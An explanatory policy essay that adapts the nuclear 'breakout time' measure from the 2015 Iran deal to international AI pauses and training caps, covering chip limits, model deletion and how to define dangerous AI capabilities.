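# Breakout time as a measure for comparing AI halts and training caps

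## What breakout time measures and what it is used to compare

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach something an agreement forbids, counted from the day it decides to break the agreement and starting from what it may legally hold. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, especially the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The term has a narrower technical meaning there, which Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Washington Institute, 2015) as the time required to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon, about 27 kilograms by the IAEA's reckoning. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the measure to agreements that would limit or stop the development of dangerous AI models.

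Breakout time is appealing partly because it reduces a nuclear deal's many technical restrictions to a number of months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (2015) credits the measure with letting anyone compare scenarios, but warns against relying on it too heavily. The standard figure includes the time needed to produce the uranium but not to turn it into a bomb. It also assumes that a government would risk military strikes for a single crude device.

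Choosing what to count is even harder for AI, because there is no agreed equivalent of the 27 kilograms. An analyst has to pick both an endpoint and a starting point. The endpoint is the capability or model a state must attain to complete a breakout. The starting point is the set of models, methods and hardware the state may legally hold when it decides to cheat. Analysts who choose differently will report different breakout times for the same treaty.

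### The four-part test

A breakout time means little until someone compares it with the speed of the other side. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, describes breakout as a fait accompli: the state gets its weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. The negotiators with Iran wanted to keep that country about a year away from a bomb. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2014) objected that a year could easily run out, because whoever enforced the deal would have to find clear evidence of a violation, agree that it was serious enough to confront Iran over, and then act together. Separating those tasks leaves four quantities to estimate:

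- Breakout time, as defined above.
- Time to detect, from the decision to cheat until other states hold evidence they trust.
- Time to decide, from that evidence until those states agree on a response.
- Time to act, from the agreement on a response until the violation actually stops.

An agreement passes the test if

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Both sides of the inequality have to be measured from the same moment. If a government spends six weeks on preparations that no one could notice, those six weeks count as part of the time to detect.

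If the breakout time is 12 months and other states need 4 months to detect a violation, 3 to decide and 2 to act, their response takes 9 months and the agreement passes with 3 months to spare. The response window, the time in which other states can still usefully answer the violation, opens at month 4 and lasts 8 months, of which they need 5. If the violator hides its work for 7 months instead of 4, the response takes 12 months, the other states finish at the same time as the violator, and the agreement fails. It also fails if detection still takes 4 months but better hardware cuts the breakout time to 8 months.

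Ranking agreements by breakout time alone can mislead, as these made-up numbers show. If it again takes 3 months to decide on a response and 2 to act, an agreement with a 6-month breakout time leaves barely enough time when inspectors notice cheating within two weeks, while one with a 12-month breakout time leaves too little when detection takes 8 months.

Of the four quantities, the time to detect may vary most. Heinonen wrote for the Washington Institute that IAEA inspectors would notice an undisguised Iranian violation within perhaps two weeks. If Iran tried to conceal it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would add about a month. The time to decide is also hard to estimate. An article in The National Interest predicted "interpretation wars" over any evidence, and noted that a government that cheats in small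 steps never gives its opponents a blatant violation to rally around.

All of this assumes that the violator starts from what it has declared. A state could instead reach the forbidden capability from hidden facilities and stocks, which the nuclear literature calls sneak-out. It may then be closer to that capability than others believe when it starts, and they may detect the breakout only after it has happened, or never.

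### Why AI agreements count chips

Centrifuges set the pace of a uranium breakout, and specialised chips largely set the pace of an AI breakout because they do the computation needed to train a model. During training, a program runs through an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical values inside the model, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

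A large training run needs many chips because a single chip would take far too long. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak in a number format common in training. If it sustained 40% of that, a single H100 would need about 240 years to train DeepSeek-V3. A thousand H100s working together with no loss of efficiency would need about 87 days, and ten thousand would need about nine days.

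States own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is approximate because it uses only speed, and chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

Governments can monitor AI development by tracking chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gives four reasons chips are suited to this: advanced training requires many of them, large numbers of them are detectable, anyone can count them, and few companies make them. Barnett and Scher also expect this advantage to erode. Algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing needed for a given capability, could allow smaller clusters to produce dangerous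 AI, and more countries could learn to make their own chips.

### Training caps, halts and the chips already installed

A training cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP but leaves in place the hardware that could perform them. For example, the main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft Andrea Miotti worked on, is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, and the strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

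Some proposals limit speed as well, and this matters a good deal for breakout time. Two of the proposals in that comparison prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP, but one sets its limit on speed at 10^19 FLOP per second and the other at 10^20. A cluster running flat out at the lower speed would take more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. At the higher speed it would take under four months. (A state with several legal clusters might split one run among them and finish sooner.)

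A halt goes further than a cap by stopping the development of more capable AI altogether, usually with controls on chips. Barnett and Scher favour a global moratorium on dangerous development and deployment that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that progress is safe to resume. They would still permit some work, such as narrow AI systems for biology and medicine.

Under either kind of agreement, negotiators must decide what to do with existing chips. The least restrictive option is to leave them where they are. A breakout then consists of little more than the forbidden training run, so the agreement depends entirely on quick detection and response.

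States could instead move the chips into a small number of declared, monitored sites, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Consolidation shortens the time to detect a breakout, because inspectors know where to look and a large cluster anywhere else is suspect. It may also shorten the time to act, because there are fewer sites to shut down. It does little to lengthen a breakout from the declared sites, because the chips are no slower than before.

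Disabling the chips lengthens breakout time because the violator has to restore them before training can begin. The added time depends on how hard the damage is to undo. Destroying the chips or shipping them out of the country adds the most time, because the violator has to make, buy or smuggle new ones and then build somewhere to run them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around 4 months, and the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale at 12 months. Suppose the forbidden run takes 3 months. A state that still has its data centres breaks out in 3 months, well before the other states complete the 9-month response in the earlier example. A state that has a secret stock of chips but must first build a data centre needs between 7 and 15 months,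 so the others may or may not respond in time. If it must also manufacture the chips, they have much more time.

Under a training cap, companies would keep most of their AI chips busy with inference (answering users' requests) and other permitted work. This is a large part of what makes a cap easier to accept than a halt. But many of the same chips can also train models. A government that decided to cheat could divert them to a forbidden training run, though it would lose the services they had provided. The relevant quantity is therefore the legal compute stock, which is all the AI chips a state may keep under the agreement, whether idle or busy.

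Inspectors could try to make the switch harder to make or easier to detect. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests recomputing a sample of a data centre's outputs to confirm that the chips are serving users. It also suggests unplugging cables between racks or limiting bandwidth, since chips that train a model together must constantly exchange their results. A third suggestion is to erase clusters from time to time, which would destroy the saved progress of a secret run. Its author knew of no prototype that verified inference to the required standard, and considered it an open question whether one could be ready quickly.

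### How the term entered AI governance

The term "breakout time" seems to have entered AI governance in May 2025 with Barnett and Scher's agenda, which represents the views of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the institute as a whole. The agenda groups about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. It uses the term in several places, with a slightly different meaning each time.

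In the longest passage, on controlling AI through chips, Barnett and Scher worry that states might break an agreement by secretly developing AI or secretly making chips to support it. They define breakout time as the time an actor would need to "do particular prohibited AI activities". They ask how long China or North Korea would take to produce an H100-class chip, given different states of their supply chains. They ask the same about covert data centres, given today's data-centre capacity and various control mechanisms built into chips. They also ask whether a violator using less advanced factories would lose a factor of 1.3 or a factor of 5 in performance, and how far a rogue actor could scale up chip-making if it made this a very high priority.

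These questions are mostly about the covert path. They hardly address the more obvious route under a training cap, which is a run on declared chips that the state already operates. The agenda covers that route elsewhere, in a broader question about how long an actor would need to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting positions. The times to reach these three endpoints could easily differ by years.

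The closest thing to the four-part test appears in a scenario where rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher argue that this arrangement is stable only if states can detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one country's breakout time, which here means the time needed to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of capability. They suggest that states could speed up detection by letting each other watch more closely, as the Treaty on Open Skies did with reconnaissance flights, and lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships after 1922.

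If a state legally holds an AI system that can automate AI research, its breakout time could be very short even with few chips. Barnett and Scher consider whether countries might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, but say that verifying the deletion looks difficult.

In the comments on the forum post that announced the agenda, a reader doubted that a long pause was viable, because one actor could easily defect and compliance would be hard to verify. One of the authors replied that viability depends on things people can change, such as how many actors could do something dangerous, how hard it would be and how visible. In a world without advanced AI chips, the author wrote, dangerous work would take a long time and be very easy to detect, and there were various ways to extend "breakout time". If that is right, removing the chips helps on both sides of the inequality, since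 it slows the violator and speeds up detection. The reply gave no estimate of either effect.

Barnett and Scher ask how to lengthen breakout time for a moratorium lasting years, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain, and how long breakout time needs to be. They call these questions not yet tractable and give no figure. A September 2026 essay, *AI breakout time*, later proposed one.

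## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and its one-year target

The one-year figure comes from the nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. When the negotiations began, Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of uranium within weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The US negotiators had guidance to lengthen that time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They did so by bargaining over a few quantities that are all used to calculate breakout time.

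### How to calculate a breakout time

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% U-235, and bomb designers prefer more than 90%. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Iran uses centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many of them in a cascade, where each machine passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

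The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting a given job requires. It depends on the share of U-235 in the feed, in the product and in the waste (the "tails"), and not on the type of machine. For F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails, the work is

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and x is the share of U-235. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material gets closer to being purely one isotope or the other. The formula therefore compares how well sorted the uranium is after enrichment with how well sorted it was before.

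In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% U-235 takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and 202 SWU if the tails contain 0.3% U-235.

The calculation also depends on how much weapon-grade uranium counts as one bomb's worth. The IAEA uses 27 kilograms, but many analysts use 25, as Albright and Burkhard do in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, a 2020 report from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. Producing 25 kilograms at 202 SWU per kilogram takes 5,050 SWU.

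How fast a country can do that work depends on how many centrifuges it has and how much each can do. Heinonen's analysis for the Washington Institute put Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, at 0.75 to 1 SWU per year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them. At 1 SWU each, they do 5,060 SWU a year, so they need almost exactly 12 months to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from natural uranium. At 0.75 SWU each, they need 16 months.

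The deal also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. By the formula above, enriching that much uranium to 3.67% takes roughly 950 SWU, work Iran would not have to repeat. The stock would yield only about 7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, too little for a bomb, so Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. Enriching both the stock and the natural uranium to weapon grade would take about 4,100 SWU, or a little under 10 months.

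Albright and Burkhard get a longer time, 12.4 months, for the same machines and stock, even though they assume Iran reinstalls some of its stored IR-1s along the way. They argue that the simple calculation underestimates breakout times for a programme like Iran's, because centrifuges break and Iran's cascades work well below the theoretical ideal. Iran also enriches in four steps, to 3.5%, 20%, 60% and weapon grade. The simplest calculation also gives a year, but this is partly a coincidence, because it ignores both the stock and these losses.

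### Why most of the work comes early

Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 5% U-235 is most of the work of reaching 93%, because it removes most of the material that the centrifuges would otherwise have to process. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. Removing 860 atoms of U-238 leaves 140 atoms, and the 7 now make up 5%. To reach 93%, a plant has to remove only about 132 more.

A real plant loses some U-235 in the tails, so the shares differ a little from this picture. Holdren calculates that 71% of the enrichment work is already done when uranium reaches 5%, and 97% when it reaches 60%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives a share of about 90% for uranium at 20%.

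This is why the existing stock matters as much as the machines. The following times are for 5,060 IR-1s at 1 SWU per year each, with no allowance for set-up or breakage:

| Starting material | Work left for 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,050 SWU | 12 months |
| The permitted 300 kg at 3.67%, then natural uranium | about 4,100 SWU | just under 10 months |
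| As much 3.67% uranium as needed | about 1,800 SWU | just over 4 months |
| As much 60% uranium as needed | about 130 SWU | under 10 days |

FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) calls low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase it borrows from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. A government that agrees to run fewer centrifuges but keeps a large stock of this uranium has given up much less than it seems.

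### From two or three months to a year

Shortly before the deal took effect, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and about 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Albright and Burkhard put its breakout time then at 2.2 months, in line with the common estimate of two to three months. The negotiators could not have reached a one-year breakout time by cutting only the centrifuges or only the uranium stock. A simple calculation gives just over 4 months for 5,060 centrifuges with plenty of low-enriched uranium, and less than 3 months for 18,000 centrifuges with only 300 kilograms of it.

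Iran therefore did both. It cut the centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, from over 16,000 to 5,060 and stored the dismantled ones under IAEA monitoring, as the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* describes. Another 1,044 centrifuges stayed at a second plant, Fordow, without nuclear material. In December 2015 a ship carried over 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium material from Iran to Russia. In *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*, Kerry credited this shipment with more than tripling the old breakout estimate of two to three months. Iran had been removing centrifuges for two months by then, which probably helps explain such a large effect.

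The deal also blocked Iran's path to a bomb made with plutonium, the other material that can fuel one. Iran removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled the openings with concrete, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. This did not affect the one-year figure, which covers only uranium.

### Which of these steps Iran could undo quickly

Iran could most easily reverse the storage of its centrifuges, but experts disagreed about how quickly. The machines were intact and still at Natanz, along with their piping, cooling systems and electronics. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center called it plausible that Iran could restart them all within 45 days, as Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, had warned. Brookings thought this would take much longer. Installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges is delicate work, and Iran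 had added only about 11,000 in two years of rapid expansion. Albright and Burkhard assume an even slower pace of two cascades, or roughly 340 IR-1s, a month.

The most important of the stored machines were a thousand IR-2ms, a later model that does about 3.6 SWU per year each. Together they would have added about 70% to Iran's permitted capacity. Albright and Burkhard estimate that Iran could have reinstalled them within three months, cutting the breakout time from 12.4 months to seven or eight. The US Department of Energy assumed in its estimate that Iran would leave them in storage, but it is hard to see why a government racing for a bomb would do that. When Iran began to breach the deal in 2019, it brought back some of its IR-2ms early on.

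Some critics wanted Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges instead of storing them. Brookings called this the worst option for the IR-1s, because Iran would have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out. A legal factory would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to spot parts going to a secret plant. This is a good argument for keeping a modest number of spares, but a much weaker one for keeping the IR-2ms, which Iran was not using to enrich uranium.

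Iran could not recover the uranium it had sent to Russia and would have had to produce more. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1s to produce 100 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride a month. At that rate, Iran would need nine or ten months to go from 300 kilograms to the roughly 1,250 needed for a bomb. Iran's actual pace was slightly faster. It passed the 300-kilogram limit around the start of July 2019 and held about 1,510 kilograms by the following February, though some of that was not enriched enough to be useful in a breakout.

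The Arak core was probably the hardest to restore. The IAEA (2016) noted that it stayed in Iran, but it had been filled with concrete, so Iran would have needed a new one. Iran also had no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel.

Iran's breakout time would have shortened in the deal's later years even if Iran had complied. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* projected that limits on advanced centrifuges would hold Iran's total enrichment capacity steady in years 11 to 13. But in 2016 the Associated Press obtained Iran's confidential enrichment plan, which allowed capacity to grow about two and a half times over those years. Based on the plan, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated a breakout time of four months by year 13 (2029). Albright warned the Senate that it could shrink to days after year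 15.

### What happened to the estimate after 2018

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. The estimated breakout time did not change at first, because Iran kept to the limits. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put it at about a year, according to the Arms Control Association.

Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019, announcing each step to the IAEA beforehand. By February 2020 it had nearly enough low-enriched uranium to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium without using natural uranium, which would let it skip the first and longest of the four enrichment steps. It then installed better centrifuges and enriched some of its uranium to 60%. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that US estimates of breakout time had fallen to about a week by 2022. *Iran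 Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reports a September 2023 estimate of 12 days from the Institute for Science and International Security.

| Date | Estimated time to one bomb's worth of uranium | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | 1 to 1.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| Just before January 2016 | 2.2 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| January 2016 | 12.4 months (7 to 8 with the stored IR-2ms) | Albright and Burkhard |
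| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2023 | 12 days | Bernard |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

A one-week breakout time fails the four-part test because it is shorter than the two weeks Heinonen allowed for detection alone. JINSA (2022), a US think tank, warned that any breakout time below two months could strain the ability of the United States and its partners to detect a breakout and respond.

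State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not to the full 12 months, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Iran would keep that knowledge even if it shipped out uranium and dismantled machines. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in January 2022 that the breakout time would be only five to six months if Iran stored its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, as reported in JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*.

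In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. More strikes followed in a second war that began in February 2026. US and Iranian officials have said this year that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but the Congressional Research Service described the state of the programme as unclear in an October 2026 update.

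The strikes probably did more damage to the machines than to the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% as of 13 June 2025, and believes the material is still in the country. But the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it.

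The IAEA also does not know where one of the enrichment plants is. Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. As of November 2026 they had not seen the plant and did not know whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

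No one outside the intelligence agencies can calculate a reliable breakout time from this. Holdren says it is impossible to know where Iran stands, but he calculates that if it still had 1% of its centrifuges, perhaps 200 machines, they could do at least 1,000 SWU a year. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, they would need about seven weeks to make the first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. According to Aaj TV's *US intelligence* (2026), US intelligence still believed in the spring of 2026 that Iran would need up to a year, but that estimate covers building a weapon as well as enriching the uranium.

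### Objections to the measure

People often confuse those two times. Bernard's 2023 article had a headline about a nuclear weapon in 12 days, although the estimate covered only the fuel. After enrichment, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape it into a core, combine it with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile or another delivery system. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said "several months" in 2023, while the estimates in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 were six months for the uranium and about two years for a bomb.

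In 2015, leaving out the time needed to build the weapon made little difference. US intelligence assessed that building it would take about a year and that Iran could do this while enriching uranium, so the estimates for the uranium and for a finished weapon were both about a year. By 2022, the uranium estimate had fallen to a week, while the weapon estimate was still about a year.

Albright and Burkhard defend ending the breakout measure when Iran has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They argue that work on the weapon itself would probably take place at secret sites, might already be partly complete, and might escape notice until Iran tested a device. They therefore see enrichment as the last stage at which other states can count on stopping a bomb. The Arms Control Association replies that there would still be time to intervene afterwards, and that treating the uranium as the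 point of no return can be used to justify a military strike. Both points seem right. A government planning inspections has good reason to use the time needed to produce the uranium, but a government deciding whether to strike this month also needs to know how long a finished weapon would take.

The one-year estimate also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Past cases support this view, since all six countries found to have violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty through illicit nuclear activities had covert facilities, according to *Nuclear 101* (2025), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

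The speed of a covert breakout depends on the centrifuges and enriched uranium a state has available. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could produce enough material for a bomb in about 3.1 months. They assume the plant would have the 900 kilograms or more of low-enriched uranium it needed, but the deal allowed only 300. According to Defense One, a breakout using only secret sites would have taken much longer than the official estimate.

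A plant of that size would also be hard to conceal once inspectors suspected it. Under the deal, Iran could delay access to a suspect site for up to 24 days. Albright told the Senate that this might be long enough to clear out a plant with a few hundred centrifuges at most, but probably not one with thousands. A plant with 300 IR-2ms would need more than four years to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, but only about six weeks from uranium enriched to 60%. The limits on the declared stock therefore also protected against a secret plant. For the same reason, not knowing where the 60% uranium is today is a more serious problem than not knowing how many centrifuges survived.

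Supporters of the deal relied on inspections rather than the one-year figure to cover the covert path. These included the right to visit undeclared sites, and both IAEA and US officials expressed confidence that they could detect a breakout at declared or undeclared facilities. Iran stopped allowing much of this extra monitoring in February 2021.

Another complaint is that a single number hides the assumptions behind it. The assumption about whether Iran would use its stored IR-2ms changed the estimate by about five months, yet few people who quoted "12 months" knew about it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Implementation Day Report* gave a range of 7 to 13 months instead and said that officials who claimed more than 12 should explain why Iran would leave its better machines in storage. Albright and Burkhard write that a more nuanced discussion "was not welcomed".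 Analysts also have to guess how many machines would break, how quickly Iran could reconfigure its cascades and how much uranium it would waste.

One reply is that the number was mainly a bargaining tool. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it helped quantify US goals and structure the enrichment talks. For example, negotiators could let Iran keep more uranium if it gave up more centrifuges, and check that the breakout time stayed the same. The assumptions matter less for that purpose, as long as they are the same on both sides of a comparison. By Albright and Burkhard's figures, the deal at least tripled the breakout time even if Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms. But other states might have been able to respond within twelve months and not within seven, so the hidden assumption could determine whether they would have had enough time.

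Breakout time also measures a state's capability, not its intentions. In 2020 the Arms Control Association pointed out that Iran's breakout time had fallen sharply without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. It interpreted Iran's breaches of the deal as an attempt to press the other parties to deliver sanctions relief. In 2025, when estimated breakout time was under a week, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Albright and Burkhard would answer that they are measuring risk, not predicting a decision.

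The fall in Iran's breakout time from a year to a week shows a gap in the four-part test. The test measures time from the day a state decides to break out, and as far as anyone knows, Iran never made that decision. It shortened its breakout time over about three years, mostly in the open, and by the end other states would have had almost no time to respond if it had decided to break out.

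## A 2026 proposal to set an AI pause by breakout time

The essay *AI breakout time* appeared in September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It proposes that governments pause AI development and limit how capable a permitted model can be based on breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from that model to a dangerous one. A model that is harmless in itself could still exceed the limit if a skilled and well-funded team could use it to build a dangerous one before anyone stopped them.

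The author considers breakout time a better way to define a pause than the more familiar options. Governments could freeze every company at its present level, let trailing companies catch up with the leader, ban models above a dangerous level, or cap the number of chips or the size of training runs. None of these guarantees other states any particular amount of time to respond to a violation. A ban on dangerous models, for example, would allow a model just below the threshold, and a violator might need only weeks to cross it.

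### Why the last stretch might go fastest

AI researchers use existing models to write code, improve training methods and explore new ideas, so each stronger model should speed up work on its successor. The author infers that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities would take less time than going from 60% to 80%.

This follows only if the work does not get harder faster than the models get better. Suppose each fifth of the way would take 12 months without AI help, and the models available at 60% make research 1.5 times as fast, while those available at 80% make it twice as fast. The fourth fifth then takes 8 months and the last takes 6. But if the last fifth is harder and needs 18 months without help, it takes 9 months with help, longer than the fourth. The work may well get harder, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, as Cotra notes in *AI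 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The author contrasts this with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not help a country make the other half faster. A partly enriched stock does not speed up the centrifuges, but it leaves them much less work to do, so Iran's last stretch would have been quick too. The more important difference is that physicists can calculate how much work remains for uranium, and no one can do this for AI. The proposal to limit the starting point is closer to the Iran deal than its author suggests, since that deal also capped the enriched uranium Iran could keep.

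### The target of two to three years

The author proposes a breakout time of two to three years "at bare minimum", to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. The author would prefer a pause whose breakout time is estimated at three years but turns out to be one year over a pause whose breakout time is estimated at one year but turns out to be four months.

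Both examples allow for an estimate that is three times too long. By that standard, the target's lower end of two years is not enough, because the actual breakout time could be eight months. A government that takes the author's margin seriously should aim for three years.

The one-year minimum is also a judgement, which the author calls somewhat arbitrary, noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. A year would be enough for the nine-month response in the earlier example of the four-part test, but the author does not estimate how long states would take to detect a violation, agree on a response or act.

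### Trading models against chips

Negotiators could reach the same breakout time in different ways. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and lets each actor hold N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's less advanced Claude Fable 5.0 but allows 2N chips. The negotiators with Iran could make a similar trade between centrifuges and uranium.

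The factor of two is only an illustration. The real factor depends on how much AI research relies on chips, and a simple model that Cotra uses for another purpose gives some idea of it. She assumes that researchers' labour and the chips they use for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and chips. If people do all the work, halving the chips slows discovery by a factor of about 1.4, and a 12-month breakout takes 17 months. If AI does all the work, halving the chips also halves the labour, because AI runs on chips, and the same breakout takes 24 months. Chip limits may therefore slow a violator more as AI takes over more of the research.

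The other way to lengthen breakout time is to delete models. A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and give customers access only through company servers. If the companies deleted those weights, everyone would have to start from a weaker model. Deletion would also stop distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The author believes that Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation. The author would delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

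Deletion cannot push the starting point below the best open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep that model. The author estimates that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best private ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months on cybersecurity tests. Each stronger open release raises the lowest possible starting point, so a pause would have to stop those releases too.

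Deletion also leaves people's knowledge intact, just as dismantling centrifuges would have done in Iran. The engineers who built GPT-6 would probably need less time to build it again. A company could also keep a secret copy of the weights. Governments could track Iran's uranium as it left the country, but showing that no one has kept a copy of a file is much harder.

The proposal would tighten the limits when circumstances change. If someone leaked a method that made AI development 20% more efficient, the authority overseeing the pause might order companies to delete the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released an open model above the permitted level, the authority would reduce the number of chips each actor could hold.

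These reductions could add up. If a 20% gain in efficiency is worth about as much as 20% more chips, the authority could cancel it by cutting the chip limit by 17%. After five such leaks, the limit would be about 40% of the original. Each time, another party's actions would force states to give up models or chips they had held legally. This problem did not arise under the Iran deal, because its limits were due to loosen over time. The proposal does not explain who would run the authority or what would happen if a state refused.

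### What counts as dangerous

Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. The essay's endpoint for AI is "full autonomous" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, "and/or" the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus.

Models may reach these two endpoints at very different times. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it treated the model as High in biological and chemical risk but judged that it fell short of High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A High rating does not show that a model could carry out an attack. Still, by July it would have been too late for a treaty that used this rating as its biological endpoint, but not for one that used OpenAI's self-improvement rating.

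Self-improvement is also hard to define. The Decoder describes the full version as an AI system that designs its own successor without human help. In June 2026 Anthropic said that no one had achieved this, but also that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. A government could keep a few people involved in its research and insist that it had not reached full self-improvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts disagree about current AI research, with some seeing the beginnings of a self-improvement loop and others seeing people using fairly ordinary tools.

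Full automation may also be too late an endpoint. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic's current safety policy does include a threshold for such acceleration, which is met when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Inspectors could measure this more easily than full autonomy, at least if a company opened its records. But Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic already has.

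Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

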